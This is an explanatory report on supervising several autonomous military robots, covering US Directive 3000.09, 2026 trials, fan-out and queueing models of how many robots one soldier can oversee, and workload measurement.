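# Training soldiers to supervise several autonomous robots and check that they follow orders

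## What a soldier supervising several robots has to do

Military robots are uncrewed vehicles and aircraft that scout, carry supplies or fire weapons. For decades a person steered each one from a distance. Newer models find their own way across country, search an area and report what they detect, so an army can put one soldier in charge of several. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for automated machines, monitors them and steps in when needed. Armies mostly call the soldier who does this an operator, sometimes a swarm commander. "Operator" also covers someone flying a single drone by hand, so "supervisor" is the clearer word for a soldier who oversees several robots.

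Armies are still deciding where this new job belongs. On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November in which the project's leaders gave their team until 4 December to direct the services on career fields for robotics. They want the command to start work by October 2027.

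### From piloting to supervising

The main US policy on the subject is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines a remotely operated platform as one that a person actively controls without being on it. In this older arrangement, the operator watches one video feed and corrects the robot many times a minute. If the robot drifts left, the operator sees it at once and usually knows why, because they have just moved the stick.

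The supervisor gives a robot a destination and some limits, and the robot's software picks the path. After that, the supervisor knows only what the robot sends back. A robot on the wrong side of a boundary sends the same kind of position report as one on the right side, so the supervisor has to compare each report with the order.

In this invented example, which covers six minutes of a patrol, a sergeant supervises four ground robots (G1 to G4) and four drones (D1 to D4). All eight carry cameras, and G3 and G4 also carry machine guns. The order is to watch a crossroads from a tree line, be in position by 06:10, not cross a stream on the way, and not fire without approval.

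| Time | What reaches the supervisor | What the supervisor has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 05:52 | Position: G2 is 200 metres from the stream and heading towards it | Will it turn along the bank, or does its route cross the water? |
| 05:53 | Video: D1 shows an empty crossroads | Is the picture live, and is it the right crossroads? |
| 05:54 | Fault: D3's battery is draining faster than planned | Bring it back now, or accept a gap in the watch later? |
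| 05:55 | Target report: D2 has detected a vehicle and labels it a military truck | Is the label right, and does the truck matter to the order? |
| 05:56 | Lost link: nothing from G4 for 40 seconds | Has it stopped, or is it carrying on unseen? |
| 05:57 | Request for approval: G3 has the truck in its sights | Do the rules of engagement allow a shot, and who is near the truck? |

(Rules of engagement are a force's orders on when, where and against whom its soldiers may use weapons.)

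The 05:52 report is probably the most important message for obeying the order, but nothing marked it as urgent. G2 moves at about a metre a second, so it reaches the bank shortly after 05:55, just as D2's truck appears on the screen. By 05:57, when the sergeant is looking at a gunsight picture, G2 may have been across the stream for a minute and a half.

To interpret a silence like G4's 40 seconds, a supervisor needs to know what each robot has been set to do when it loses its link. Stopping is only one of the options. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. People picked the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could adjust its flight path and continue to the target after losing its pilot's signal.

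When a robot goes silent, the sergeant cannot tell why from the silence alone. A hill, a broken antenna and an enemy jammer can all produce the same grey icon. The causes of failure that the Department of Defense lists include malfunctions, weak communications, coding errors, cyber-attacks, jamming, decoys and spoofing (false signals, such as a fake satellite position), as well as human error and faulty interaction between person and machine.

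With most systems, a supervisor can still take over one robot and drive it by hand. This is sometimes the right choice, but it leaves the other robots unattended. How many robots one soldier can supervise depends largely on how often each needs help and how long the help takes.

### Who selects the target

Three terms from the directive come up constantly, and people mix them up constantly.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that a person has selected. It can find and track possible targets by itself and point them out to the operator. Once a person has selected targets, it can also rank them, time the shot and home in.

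Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by a person. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is one designed to let a person stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

In practice, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised robots differ in what they do when the supervisor does nothing. Suppose the sergeant is still busy with G4 at 05:57. If G3 is semi-autonomous, it waits, and the sergeant misses a target when the truck drives off. If G3 is operator-supervised, it fires and may kill a civilian. Just Security notes that academic writers draw roughly the same distinction, calling the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop".

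A soldier can supervise several robots even if none of them is an operator-supervised weapon. The sergeant supervises G3 and G4, for example, but they work as semi-autonomous weapons because the patrol's order forbids firing without approval.

The Department of Defense says a selected group must be specific, such as a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, and not a general class of target or a model of tank. So the sergeant could select "the three trucks now parked at the crossroads" and leave G3 to time its shots. If the sergeant instead told G3 to fire at "any military truck you see this morning", the robot would be selecting the targets itself, and would therefore be acting as an autonomous weapon regardless of how it was labelled.

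However, the directive doesn't specify whether drones may pursue targets that scatter after being selected. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a formation of tanks that a scout spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. Similarly, if the three trucks leave the crossroads by three different roads, it is unclear how long the sergeant's selection remains valid.

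The same hardware can also fall into different classes depending on how an army uses it. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as weapons with an operator "on the loop", able to carry out a whole mission alone. In a 2023 interview, though, its chief executive said that a person makes the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes that policy can turn a potentially autonomous weapon into a semi-autonomous one. That seems right as a description of practice, but under the directive, a weapon with both modes counts as autonomous when officials decide whether it needs a special review. The distinction matters more immediately to a supervisor because someone can change the mode, and the sergeant needs to know which one G3 is in before 05:57.

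### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires an interface that a trained operator can readily understand, and the interface should make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status, and there must be clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

These demands are sensible, but they suit a soldier supervising one weapon much better than a soldier supervising eight. Each of the patrol's robots could have a clear display and accurate status reports, and the combined screen could still be impossible to follow. The directive doesn't limit how many weapons one person may oversee, and it includes no test of whether a person can absorb all that feedback at once.

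The training rules apply mainly to the heads of the military services, who must certify that operators have learned the system's capabilities, the doctrine and the tactics well enough to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do under realistic conditions, with an enemy interfering. The services decide for themselves what a course should contain, how long it should last and what counts as a pass.

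The time and area limits in Directive 3000.09 apply to attacks. A weapon must complete an engagement within a period and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The stream and the 06:10 deadline are limits on the patrol's movement. They are control measures, which a commander writes into an order, and they bind the patrol because the order does. The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so if G2, which has only a camera, wades across the stream, it violates the order but not the directive.

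A camera drone that finds a target for an armed robot is harder to classify. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, discusses treating the whole chain from detection to strike as one weapon system, which would require a new definition. On that view, D2, which found the truck, would be as much a part of the weapon as G3.

The directive does not require a human to approve every attack, though many people believe it does. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who then handled requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required a human in the decision to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong". The paper was discussing the 2012 version of the directive, but the 2023 version did not change this point. Its standard is "appropriate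 levels" of human judgment, a phrase that US diplomats described in 2016 as deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the weapon and the surroundings.

The directive requires a review of autonomous weapons instead of banning them. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces field it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, and so are some operator-supervised ones, including those that defend deployed robots against attacking equipment. US policy could therefore allow G3 to shoot down an incoming drone without anyone's approval. The patrol's order is stricter, and the sergeant has to enforce it.

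Just Security reads the directive as meaning that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. The text only requires such a weapon to have those approvals, and nobody has publicly reported one that has them. Officials tend to describe the position more reassuringly. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a story NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may well be true of current practice, but the directive does not require it.

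### The update ordered in June 2026

All of this may change soon, or may have changed already. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), in a letter to Hegseth, dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline is 3 September.

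As of early December, the Pentagon has not publicly released a new version of its 2023 directive. The Congressional Research Service (2026) in March and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* in July both gave January 2023 as the date of the latest revision, but both came before the deadline for the update, so they show only which version was current before then. The lack of an announcement since the deadline is decent evidence that no new version exists, because the Pentagon cleared the 2023 directive for public release and could be expected to do the same with its successor. An unannounced update is still possible, since the department revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public, as NDTV reports. Most likely, the update is three months late and the 2023 rules still apply.

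An update would have to fit the memorandum, which calls for AI systems that are controllable. It defines that as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, which nearly describes the supervisor's job. The memorandum also calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and this aim worries Gallego. He asked Hegseth how the department would prevent friendly fire if a hurried revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

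The directive's yearly review may matter as much to people who train supervisors as its content does. CSIS points out that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. If the definitions can change every year, a soldier certified one year could be working under different definitions the next.

### What armies are trying out in 2026

The trial closest to the patrol took place on 15 October at Fort Knox, Kentucky, where DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran four driverless ground vehicles as a team. They came from RACER, a programme to develop vehicles that drive themselves off-road at least as fast as a human could drive them. In January, DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) had described the programme as near its end, after years of testing with the Army and the Marine Corps.

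OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, a Spanish news report that draws on the Army's own article, gives the fullest account of what the humans did. A simulated warning arrived from satellite imagery. An operator gave the four vehicles their mission and set the route by marking a grid over passable ground. The vehicles then scanned the terrain with their own sensors. The lead vehicle drove up a track carrying a drone in a closed box while the other three waited behind. Halfway up a hill, it detected a possible target, stopped, and waited for orders. Two more vehicles moved up to cover it, a simulated rocket hit a target about 275 metres away, and the last vehicle came forward.

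*Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes the robots as able to coordinate attacks, and in a sense they did. DARPA's technical adviser Jason Gregory says in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* that movement and detection were autonomous but that the robots "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger". This was a semi-autonomous weapon system under the directive's definitions.

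For each detection, a person received a cropped image of what the robot had seen. A cropped image is quick to look at, but it can easily leave out whatever is next to the target. Several operators watched the vehicles' movements and communications from a room. The Fort Knox test therefore showed that four robots can search as a team and hold their fire for a human, but not that one soldier can supervise four robots, especially in the field. DARPA planned another test for December with serving soldiers, which should be more informative.

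The British Army has a set of eight drones, the same number of robots as in the patrol. Dstl, the defence ministry's science laboratory, developed this Swarm Capability Test Bed with industry after trying two competing designs, one from BlueBear, a Saab company, and one from a group of firms led by Applied Intuition. Soldiers in the Army's trials unit now fly it. They have completed eight weeks of experiments, and more will follow in 2026 and 2027. The drones fly as a group, mostly for reconnaissance. Brigadier Kieran Sheldon of Army Headquarters describes true swarms as robots that people command "as collaborative groups", so the human's job is to give the group a task. Dstl doesn't state how many people supervise the eight drones or what those people have to approve, so we can't compare their supervision with Fort Knox's.

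Other American trials show how much work robots can still require from people. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) reports that during Project Sandhills 2.0 at Fort Bragg, soldiers planned the routes for small drones in an exercise on breaching obstacles, and a counter-drone turret needed a person's authorisation before it acted. The article also describes an Army Research Laboratory simulation in which thirteen soldiers, working from a crewed control vehicle and other stations, operated two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and some shared small drones released from larger platforms. The soldiers coordinated well during the two weeks, but this was a simulation, and it used far more people per robot than a ratio of one to eight.

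The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a unit in Ukraine had used software from the company Swarmer in combat more than a hundred times, typically with one scout drone and two that dropped bombs. People chose the target area and authorised the strike, and the drones coordinated the timing and order of their attacks. The crew consisted of three people: a planner, a drone operator and a navigator. That is one person per drone, but the unit would have needed several more people without the software. In a later live-fire test by US forces, one person oversaw three attack drones.

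The Pentagon wants to go further. In January 2026 it opened a prize contest worth up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would let a commander direct many robots of different makes in plain language. The commander would state the desired effect, limits, timing and priorities, and the software would turn them into instructions for each vehicle. The sergeant could say "watch the crossroads from the tree line by 06:10, and don't cross the stream". This would be a much faster way to give the order, but the sergeant would also have to check that the software had identified the right stream.

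## Working out how many robots one soldier can supervise

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reviews simulations in which one person controlled from one to twelve aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles. That range is too wide to be much help to a commander deciding whether a sergeant can supervise eight robots. The number depends on the robots, the ground and the order they are given, so engineers usually start with a formula called fan-out and put in times measured for the job.

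### The fan-out formula

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably before it needs the supervisor again. Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to deal with one robot's request, including finding out what is wrong, deciding what to do and instructing the robot.

Suppose each of the patrol's robots works for 240 seconds on average and then needs 20 seconds of the sergeant's attention. While G1 is working, the sergeant has time for 240 / 20 = 12 other robots, one after another. As the twelfth goes back to work, G1 needs attention again. Counting G1, that makes 13:

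Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 240 / 20 + 1 = 13

Whether a robot is performing "acceptably" depends partly on its orders, so the manufacturer alone can't supply its neglect time. A robot whose motor and camera work might run for 240 seconds before anything breaks. But if it is moving at one metre a second towards a stream it must not cross, and the stream is 100 metres away, the sergeant can neglect it for at most 100 seconds. For robots in that position, fan-out is 100 / 20 + 1 = 6.

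Even when the times are right, the sergeant can supervise 13 robots only if each one requests help exactly when the sergeant finishes with the one before, and only if the sergeant works without a pause for the whole patrol. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people's performance dropped significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time.

### When requests queue

Real requests come at irregular intervals, so some robots have to wait. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a standard model for this, which originally described a mechanic looking after several machines that break down at random.

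Let N be the number of robots and k the number that need the sergeant at a given moment, including the one getting attention. The model gives each value of k a weight, starting with 1 for k = 0. To get the next weight, multiply by the number of robots still working and by 20/240. With eight robots, the weight for one request is 8 × 20/240 = 0.667, the weight for two is 0.667 × 7 × 20/240 = 0.389, and so on up to eight. The nine weights add up to 2.366. The sergeant is idle only when k is 0, so the idle share, P0, is 1 / 2.366, or 42%. For any N:

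P0 = 1 / (sum over k from 0 to N of [N! / (N − k)!] × (20/240)^k)

Here N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1.

The average wait follows from the idle share. The sergeant completes (1 − P0) / 20 requests a second, spread over N robots, so each robot gets a turn every 20N / (1 − P0) seconds. It spends 240 of those seconds working and 20 with the sergeant. The rest is waiting:

Mean wait = 20N / (1 − P0) − 260 seconds

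| Robots | Sergeant busy | Mean wait | Requests that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 58% | 17 seconds | 9% |
| 10 | 70% | 27 seconds | 15% |
| 12 | 80% | 39 seconds | 26% |
| 13 | 85% | 48 seconds | 32% |
| 16 | 94% | 81 seconds | 55% |

At 13 robots, the fan-out figure, the sergeant is idle 15% of the time, but the average request still waits 48 seconds because requests arrive unevenly and some come in while the sergeant is busy. In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Lewis and Chien cite earlier work in which even moderate variation in neglect time could leave an operator waiting 90% of the time. Under the 70% rule, this patrol's limit is ten robots, and eight leaves some margin.

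The margin is smaller than it looks because those percentages cover only requests. The sergeant also has to check ordinary position reports, such as the one G2 sent as it approached the stream, in whatever time is left. With eight robots, that is about 25 seconds in each minute, or three seconds per robot. With twelve, it is one second per robot.

The model assumes that working spells and interactions vary at random and that one robot's trouble is unrelated to another's. It also assumes that the sergeant handles one request at a time, notices the next as soon as they are free, and never slows down. Taking urgent requests first doesn't change the average wait, because if G3's request to fire is handled first, another robot waits longer. Even 17 seconds may be too long for some attack decisions.

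The assumption that requests arrive independently is probably the least realistic of these. If a jammer cuts off all eight robots together, the sergeant gets eight requests at once. At 20 seconds each, the last robot waits 140 seconds and the average wait is 70 seconds, about four times the figure in the table. A single truck can also cause several requests at once, when one robot reports it, another asks permission to fire at it and a third has to move out of the way. In one part of their own experiment, Cummings and Mitchell found that most of the queueing came from a few long queues late in the mission, when several difficult changes of plan coincided.

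### Waits that a queue doesn't explain

People also fail to notice that a robot needs them. Cummings and Mitchell divide a robot's waiting time into three parts: while the supervisor works on its problem, while it queues behind other robots, and while it needs help but the supervisor hasn't realised. They put the last part down to a loss of situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. They treat the first part as interaction time already and add the other two to the formula:

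Corrected fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With the 17-second queue for eight robots, the patrol's figure is 240 / 37 + 1, or about 7.5, slightly below the eight robots the sergeant has. If the sergeant also took an average of 20 seconds to notice each request, the figure would be 5.2.

To measure these waits, the researchers had twelve people, nine of them officer cadets or serving officers, each supervise four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. On average, working on a problem took 82 seconds, queueing took 35 seconds and unnoticed waiting took 264 seconds. The researchers counted a wait as unnoticed only if the participant was doing nothing else at the time. Typically, the participant had forgotten to fire and left an aircraft circling, or had let one fly into a threat area.

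The participants used four versions of the planning software, with three people assigned to each. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the participant objected within 30 seconds. Including the waits lowered estimated capacity by 36% even with this version, and by up to 67% with the others. Participants did badly with the version that showed upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, because they became absorbed in fixing the schedule and lost track of the aircraft.

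These percentages are rough because each version had three people, but cuts of that size would reduce the patrol's 13 to somewhere between four and eight.

### What the formulas can and can't predict

An army would like to run a cheap trial with a few robots and calculate from it how many a soldier can supervise. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested whether such a calculation works. Twelve people, mostly students, sent simulated robots into a maze to collect objects, in eight-minute sessions with two, four, six or eight robots. They lost any robot still inside when time ran out. The number of objects collected rose up to six robots and then levelled off, while losses rose sharply between four robots and six. The best number was therefore between four and six, depending on how much losing a robot matters compared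 with collecting an object.

None of the four published methods tested consistently predicted how many robots one person could supervise. The basic fan-out formula gave higher estimates when the measurements came from sessions with more robots. Interaction time hardly changed between sessions, but neglect time changed a lot. With two robots, people had time to keep adjusting the routes, which shortened the periods when the robots worked without intervention. With eight, people left the robots alone for longer, and the robots were also travelling deeper into the maze.

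The version with waiting time gave steadier answers, but they were too low. One likely reason is that it counts a robot's time in the queue as time the supervisor spends on that robot, although the supervisor is working with another robot then. The patrol's 7.5 is therefore somewhat pessimistic, at least as far as queueing goes.

Crandall and Cummings did better with a simulation that modelled how robots performed with and without attention, how people chose which robot to help next, and how long the choice took. Its predictions followed the real trends in objects collected and robots lost, but were slightly pessimistic. They became less accurate the further the predicted team size was from the measured one, particularly when the measurements came from two robots. Participants also got worse at picking the right robot to help as the team grew, which a small trial can't reveal. So a trial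 with six robots might be a reasonable basis for giving a soldier eight, but a trial with two is a poor one. The maze figure doesn't carry over to the field, because the simulated robots always had exact position data.

A more recent experiment with better automation had similar results. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) calculated a fan-out of 10.6 for drones inspecting buildings. Six experienced drone pilots then supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones for seven minutes each, using headsets that showed a miniature 3D model of the area. The researchers paused the simulation to ask what the drones were doing. Average scores on drone status and safety fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen.

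Each drone also covered fewer inspection points as the number of drones grew, averaging 39.6 with five drones, 38.2 with ten and 32.1 with fifteen. Total coverage still rose by about a quarter between ten and fifteen drones, so fifteen would be the best choice if only output mattered. But a soldier supervising a patrol with machine guns and a forbidden stream needs to know whether a robot is in trouble, and for that the limit would be well below fifteen.

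Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 as an upper bound and five to ten as the practical range. One pilot called five comfortable and ten "pushing it", and would fly fifteen only in a simulator. This was routine inspection work with no enemy, so an army should probably expect a soldier to supervise fewer.

### Fewer robots or more autonomy

If the calculation shows that the sergeant has too many robots, the most reliable fix is to take some away. With six robots instead of eight, the sergeant is busy 44% of the time and the average wait falls to 10 seconds. But the patrol then has two fewer cameras to watch the crossroads, or has to leave a gun behind.

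Better robots can achieve the same without giving up coverage. If each one works for 480 seconds instead of 240 before it needs help, fan-out rises to 25 and the average wait with eight robots is 7 seconds. If the neglect time stays at 240 seconds but a better screen cuts interaction time to 10, fan-out is also 25, but the average wait is less than 4 seconds. The formula gives the same fan-out for both improvements, although a robot waiting for permission to fire would benefit more from the second.

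Hurrying people is a poor way to shorten their interactions with robots. Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli, in *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots*, had pairs of people search for simulated disaster victims with 24 robots. In some sessions, the software suggested moving on after 30 seconds with one robot. In others, it switched the person to another robot five seconds after that suggestion. Neither version significantly changed the number of victims found overall. When each person had their own twelve robots, the suggestion cut the time people took to mark a victim who had appeared on camera from 103 seconds to 88. The forced switch raised it to 129 seconds, perhaps because people had to work out again what they were looking at.

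Longer neglect times can also be misleading. A robot that has mistaken one stream for another doesn't request help, because its map shows it in the right place, so in the measurements it appears to work well for longer. Before accepting a neglect time of 480 seconds, a commander would need to know that someone checked that the robots were following the order during those eight minutes, and didn't just count their requests for help.

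### Commanding the robots as a group

Fan-out is calculated as if the supervisor dealt with robots one at a time and each had a separate task, so it can underestimate how many robots one person can command as a group. Giving a group one order takes about as long for eight robots as for four. Operators can also prepare group manoeuvres, called plays, in advance and start each with a single command. In one field trial a single person commanded more than 100 robots, which would be impractical if each needed its own instructions.

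The objection is right that a soldier can give orders to a group as a whole. But each robot runs out of battery or loses its link separately, and each has a different view of a target, so more robots produce more exceptions for the soldier to handle. Tom's Hardware reports that even the robot team at Fort Knox needed a person's approval to fire.

How much group commands help depends on the exceptions they can't handle. Suppose half of the requests in the patrol are routine, such as a robot asking where to go next, and group commands remove all of them. Each robot then goes 480 seconds between requests, and fan-out rises from 13 to 25. Sixteen robots would keep the sergeant busy 61% of the time, down from 94%.

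However, the remaining requests are likely to be the harder ones. If they take 40 seconds each instead of 20, fan-out is 480 / 40 + 1, which is 13 again. Eight robots would keep the sergeant as busy as before, but the average wait would double to 34 seconds.

The pilots in the *FleetScape* experiment moved towards this kind of work of their own accord. They adjusted routes to improve coverage when they had five drones, but with fifteen they mostly left the drones on autopilot and stepped in when something went wrong. Two of them asked for a way to group drones, for example by building. Xu and colleagues think this is worth doing but difficult, because a command to a group must still account for the state of each drone in it.

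Robots that cooperate can also need more attention than independent ones. Wang and colleagues give the example of steering two robots by hand to push a box, which takes a person's full attention. The patrol's robots don't need such close coordination, but G3 shouldn't fire at the truck while D2 is losing sight of it, so the sergeant may have to attend to both at once.

The number of robots still matters under group command, but less. For planning, it is probably more useful to know how many exceptions reach the supervisor each minute and how many can arrive at once when something goes wrong for the whole group.

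### Adding a second supervisor

A second soldier could take over half of the patrol's eight robots, or the two soldiers could share all eight, with whoever is free taking the next request. According to queueing theory, splitting the robots four and four would cut the average wait from 17 seconds to about 5, while sharing them would cut it to about 1, because a request would wait only when both soldiers were busy. The estimate for sharing assumes that the soldiers lose no time talking and never both go to the same robot.

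Experiments have found a much smaller advantage, and sometimes none. In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009) gave pairs of people 24 simulated search robots. Pairs who split the robots, twelve to each person, searched slightly more ground than pairs who shared all 24, but found no more victims. *Teams for Teams* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2010) tested team organisation with and without automatic route planning and called its effects "equivocal".

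Gao and colleagues also compared the two arrangements, using 24 pairs. Performance was similar, but people who shared reported less workload, especially effort and frustration. Workload was lower mainly for the more heavily loaded member of each pair, so the stronger partner was probably doing some of the weaker one's work. Pairs who shared talked for an average of 178 seconds in a 25-minute session, compared with 53 seconds for the others. Among the pairs who shared, those who talked more made fewer errors.

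The advantage is much smaller than the queue calculation suggests. Wang and colleagues plausibly attribute this to their robots seldom getting stuck. Most of the work was watching the video for victims, so there were few requests for a free partner to take. Sharing might be more useful when robots need frequent help.

In their own experiment, the researchers let 30 pairs of people decide how to share 24 robots. Eleven pairs controlled all the robots jointly, twelve divided them up, and seven mixed the two approaches. The joint pairs found more victims and marked their positions more accurately, but they also missed more victims who appeared on camera. Part of this difference came from automatic route planning, which by itself led to both more finds and more misses. Eight of the eleven joint pairs had robots that planned their own routes, compared with three of the twelve pairs that divided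 the robots. After accounting for planning, the researchers still found that team organisation affected the number of victims found per area searched, but the evidence was fairly weak.

When people shared robots, they also ended up deleting nearly half of their victim markings, compared with about 16% when each person had their own robots. Some of these deletions only removed duplicates, where both people had marked the same victim. Such mix-ups matter more to soldiers than to rescuers, because soldiers can't undo the result if both answer G3's request to fire, or if each assumes the other has refused it. It would be sensible for the patrol's two supervisors to share the cameras and the battery alarms, but for one named soldier to have charge of each armed robot.

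People often divide work by type without being told to. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had people search simulated buildings for bombs, alone or in pairs. The harder version had six robots that detected bombs and eight that cleared mines, and in many pairs one person concentrated on the mines. Pairs that divided the mine-clearing robots more unequally found more mines (correlation 0.89).

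However, the pairs found few extra mines, averaging 30.5 compared with 28 for a person working alone. Most of the mines lay near the doors, and once those were gone, the rest were hard to find. But each member of a pair answered 42% more of a simulated commander's questions than a person working alone, and felt 27% less time pressure. Nine of the sixteen pairs were married couples, who may work together better than two soldiers recently posted to the same vehicle.

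Whetten and colleagues then built a computer model to test how spare time affects performance. Two supervisors with five robots each, when each could have handled eight, outperformed one supervisor with ten robots and no spare time. The pair still did better after the researchers reduced its performance by 20% to account for communication between the two. The exact result depends on the model's assumptions, above all that extra attention makes a robot perform better, but it supports the idea that a supervisor's workload should stay well below the calculated maximum.

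Miyauchi, Talamali and colleagues found in *Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* that pairs of people who could lend each other robots from a swarm didn't necessarily score higher. But they could switch between working alone and together, and the swarm used less energy.

### How many soldiers the US Army uses per vehicle

An Abrams tank has a crew of four. In *Human Autonomy Teaming & the Information for Mixed Squads Laboratory*, a presentation from the Army Research Laboratory, Lane and Rexwinkle (2023) expected the next generation of combat vehicles to need less than one soldier per system. They showed a platoon shrinking from 16 soldiers to between 12 and 14 while gaining uncrewed vehicles. However, their count of systems included drones and even software agents. A route-planning program doesn't need a crew the way a tank does, so the ratio makes the new platoon look more efficient than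 it is.

Trials with real vehicles, however, have needed more soldiers than robots. Early in 2024, after tests in California, the Army expected to need five soldiers for every two robotic combat vehicles, with two operating each robot remotely and one driving the control vehicle that carried them all. In July, a cavalry platoon tried to run four robots from two control vehicles on reconnaissance and security missions. According to Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* (2024), the platoon had to add a third control vehicle. The Army didn't reveal how many soldiers were in each vehicle, but if each carried five, the total would be 15, or nearly four soldiers per robot.

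These ratios measure something different from fan-out. They include drivers, and the soldiers were steering early robots remotely, so neglect time was close to zero. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program*, the Army hoped better navigation and AI might eventually allow one operator to control several vehicles.

The Army's laboratory simulation with thirteen soldiers was more encouraging. The soldiers' ratings of their own workload stayed level as missions became more complex, Military Times reports, though the whole crew shared the work.

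## Measuring the supervisor's workload

Workload ratings stayed level in the Army's simulation, which could mean that the soldiers had capacity to spare or that the ratings missed the minutes when the work became too much. Workload is the demand a task makes on a person's attention, senses, speech and movement, relative to the person's capacity. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they ask people about it, watch how they perform or attach sensors to them, and these methods often give conflicting results.

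### Questionnaires

Most studies use the NASA Task Load Index (TLX), which Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and performance. A high performance rating means they think they did badly. NASA describes the score as a weighted average. To get the weights, people look at all 15 pairs of the six items and choose the item in each pair that added more to their workload. An item's weight is the number of times they chose it. Many researchers skip this step and take a plain average.

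Suppose the sergeant fills in the questionnaire after the patrol:

| Item | Rating (0 to 100) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 90 | 4 |
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 |
| Frustration | 60 | 1 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

The same six ratings give a weighted score of 1,110 / 15 = 74 and a plain average of 350 / 6 ≈ 58. Because the scores differ, a unit has to use one method consistently and can't apply a danger level from a study that used the other.

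The TLX is good at comparing ways of controlling robots. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 people gave an average rating of 11.9 on a 21-point scale when they steered by hand, and 9.7 when they could use ready-made shepherding movements. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies and found the questionnaire reliably sensitive to differences of this kind. However, the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), a review from George Mason University, notes that the original work tested the questionnaire's validity but did not measure its reliability.

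The bigger problem for a supervisor is that the questionnaire gives one score for the whole mission, so four quiet minutes and two desperate ones can average out to a moderate score. The ratings also depend on the kind of work. Yeh and Wickens (1984), in *Why Do Performance and Subjective Workload Measures Dissociate?*, concluded from three experiments that ratings mainly follow the number of tasks, and respond less than performance does when tasks compete for the same mental resource. If the sergeant had to watch two video feeds at once, performance could suffer badly before the ratings rose much. Ratings can also rise because someone is trying harder and doing better.

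### Measures during the mission

A colleague can ask the sergeant to rate the workload from 1 to 7 every few minutes. Each rating takes seconds and can catch a peak, but only if the question comes during it. The patrol's six minutes would fit between two questions ten minutes apart. A supervisor is also least able to answer when the workload is highest, so a missing answer is worth recording.

The control station can measure busy time without questioning the supervisor, by logging when the supervisor is dealing with a robot. *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) used busy time as a continuous proxy for workload and found that robots waited longer for attention when people were busier. But a log of clicks doesn't record thinking, so it may count a minute the sergeant spends studying D1's video as idle. It also counts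 20 seconds spent confirming a route the same as 20 seconds spent deciding whether to fire at a truck.

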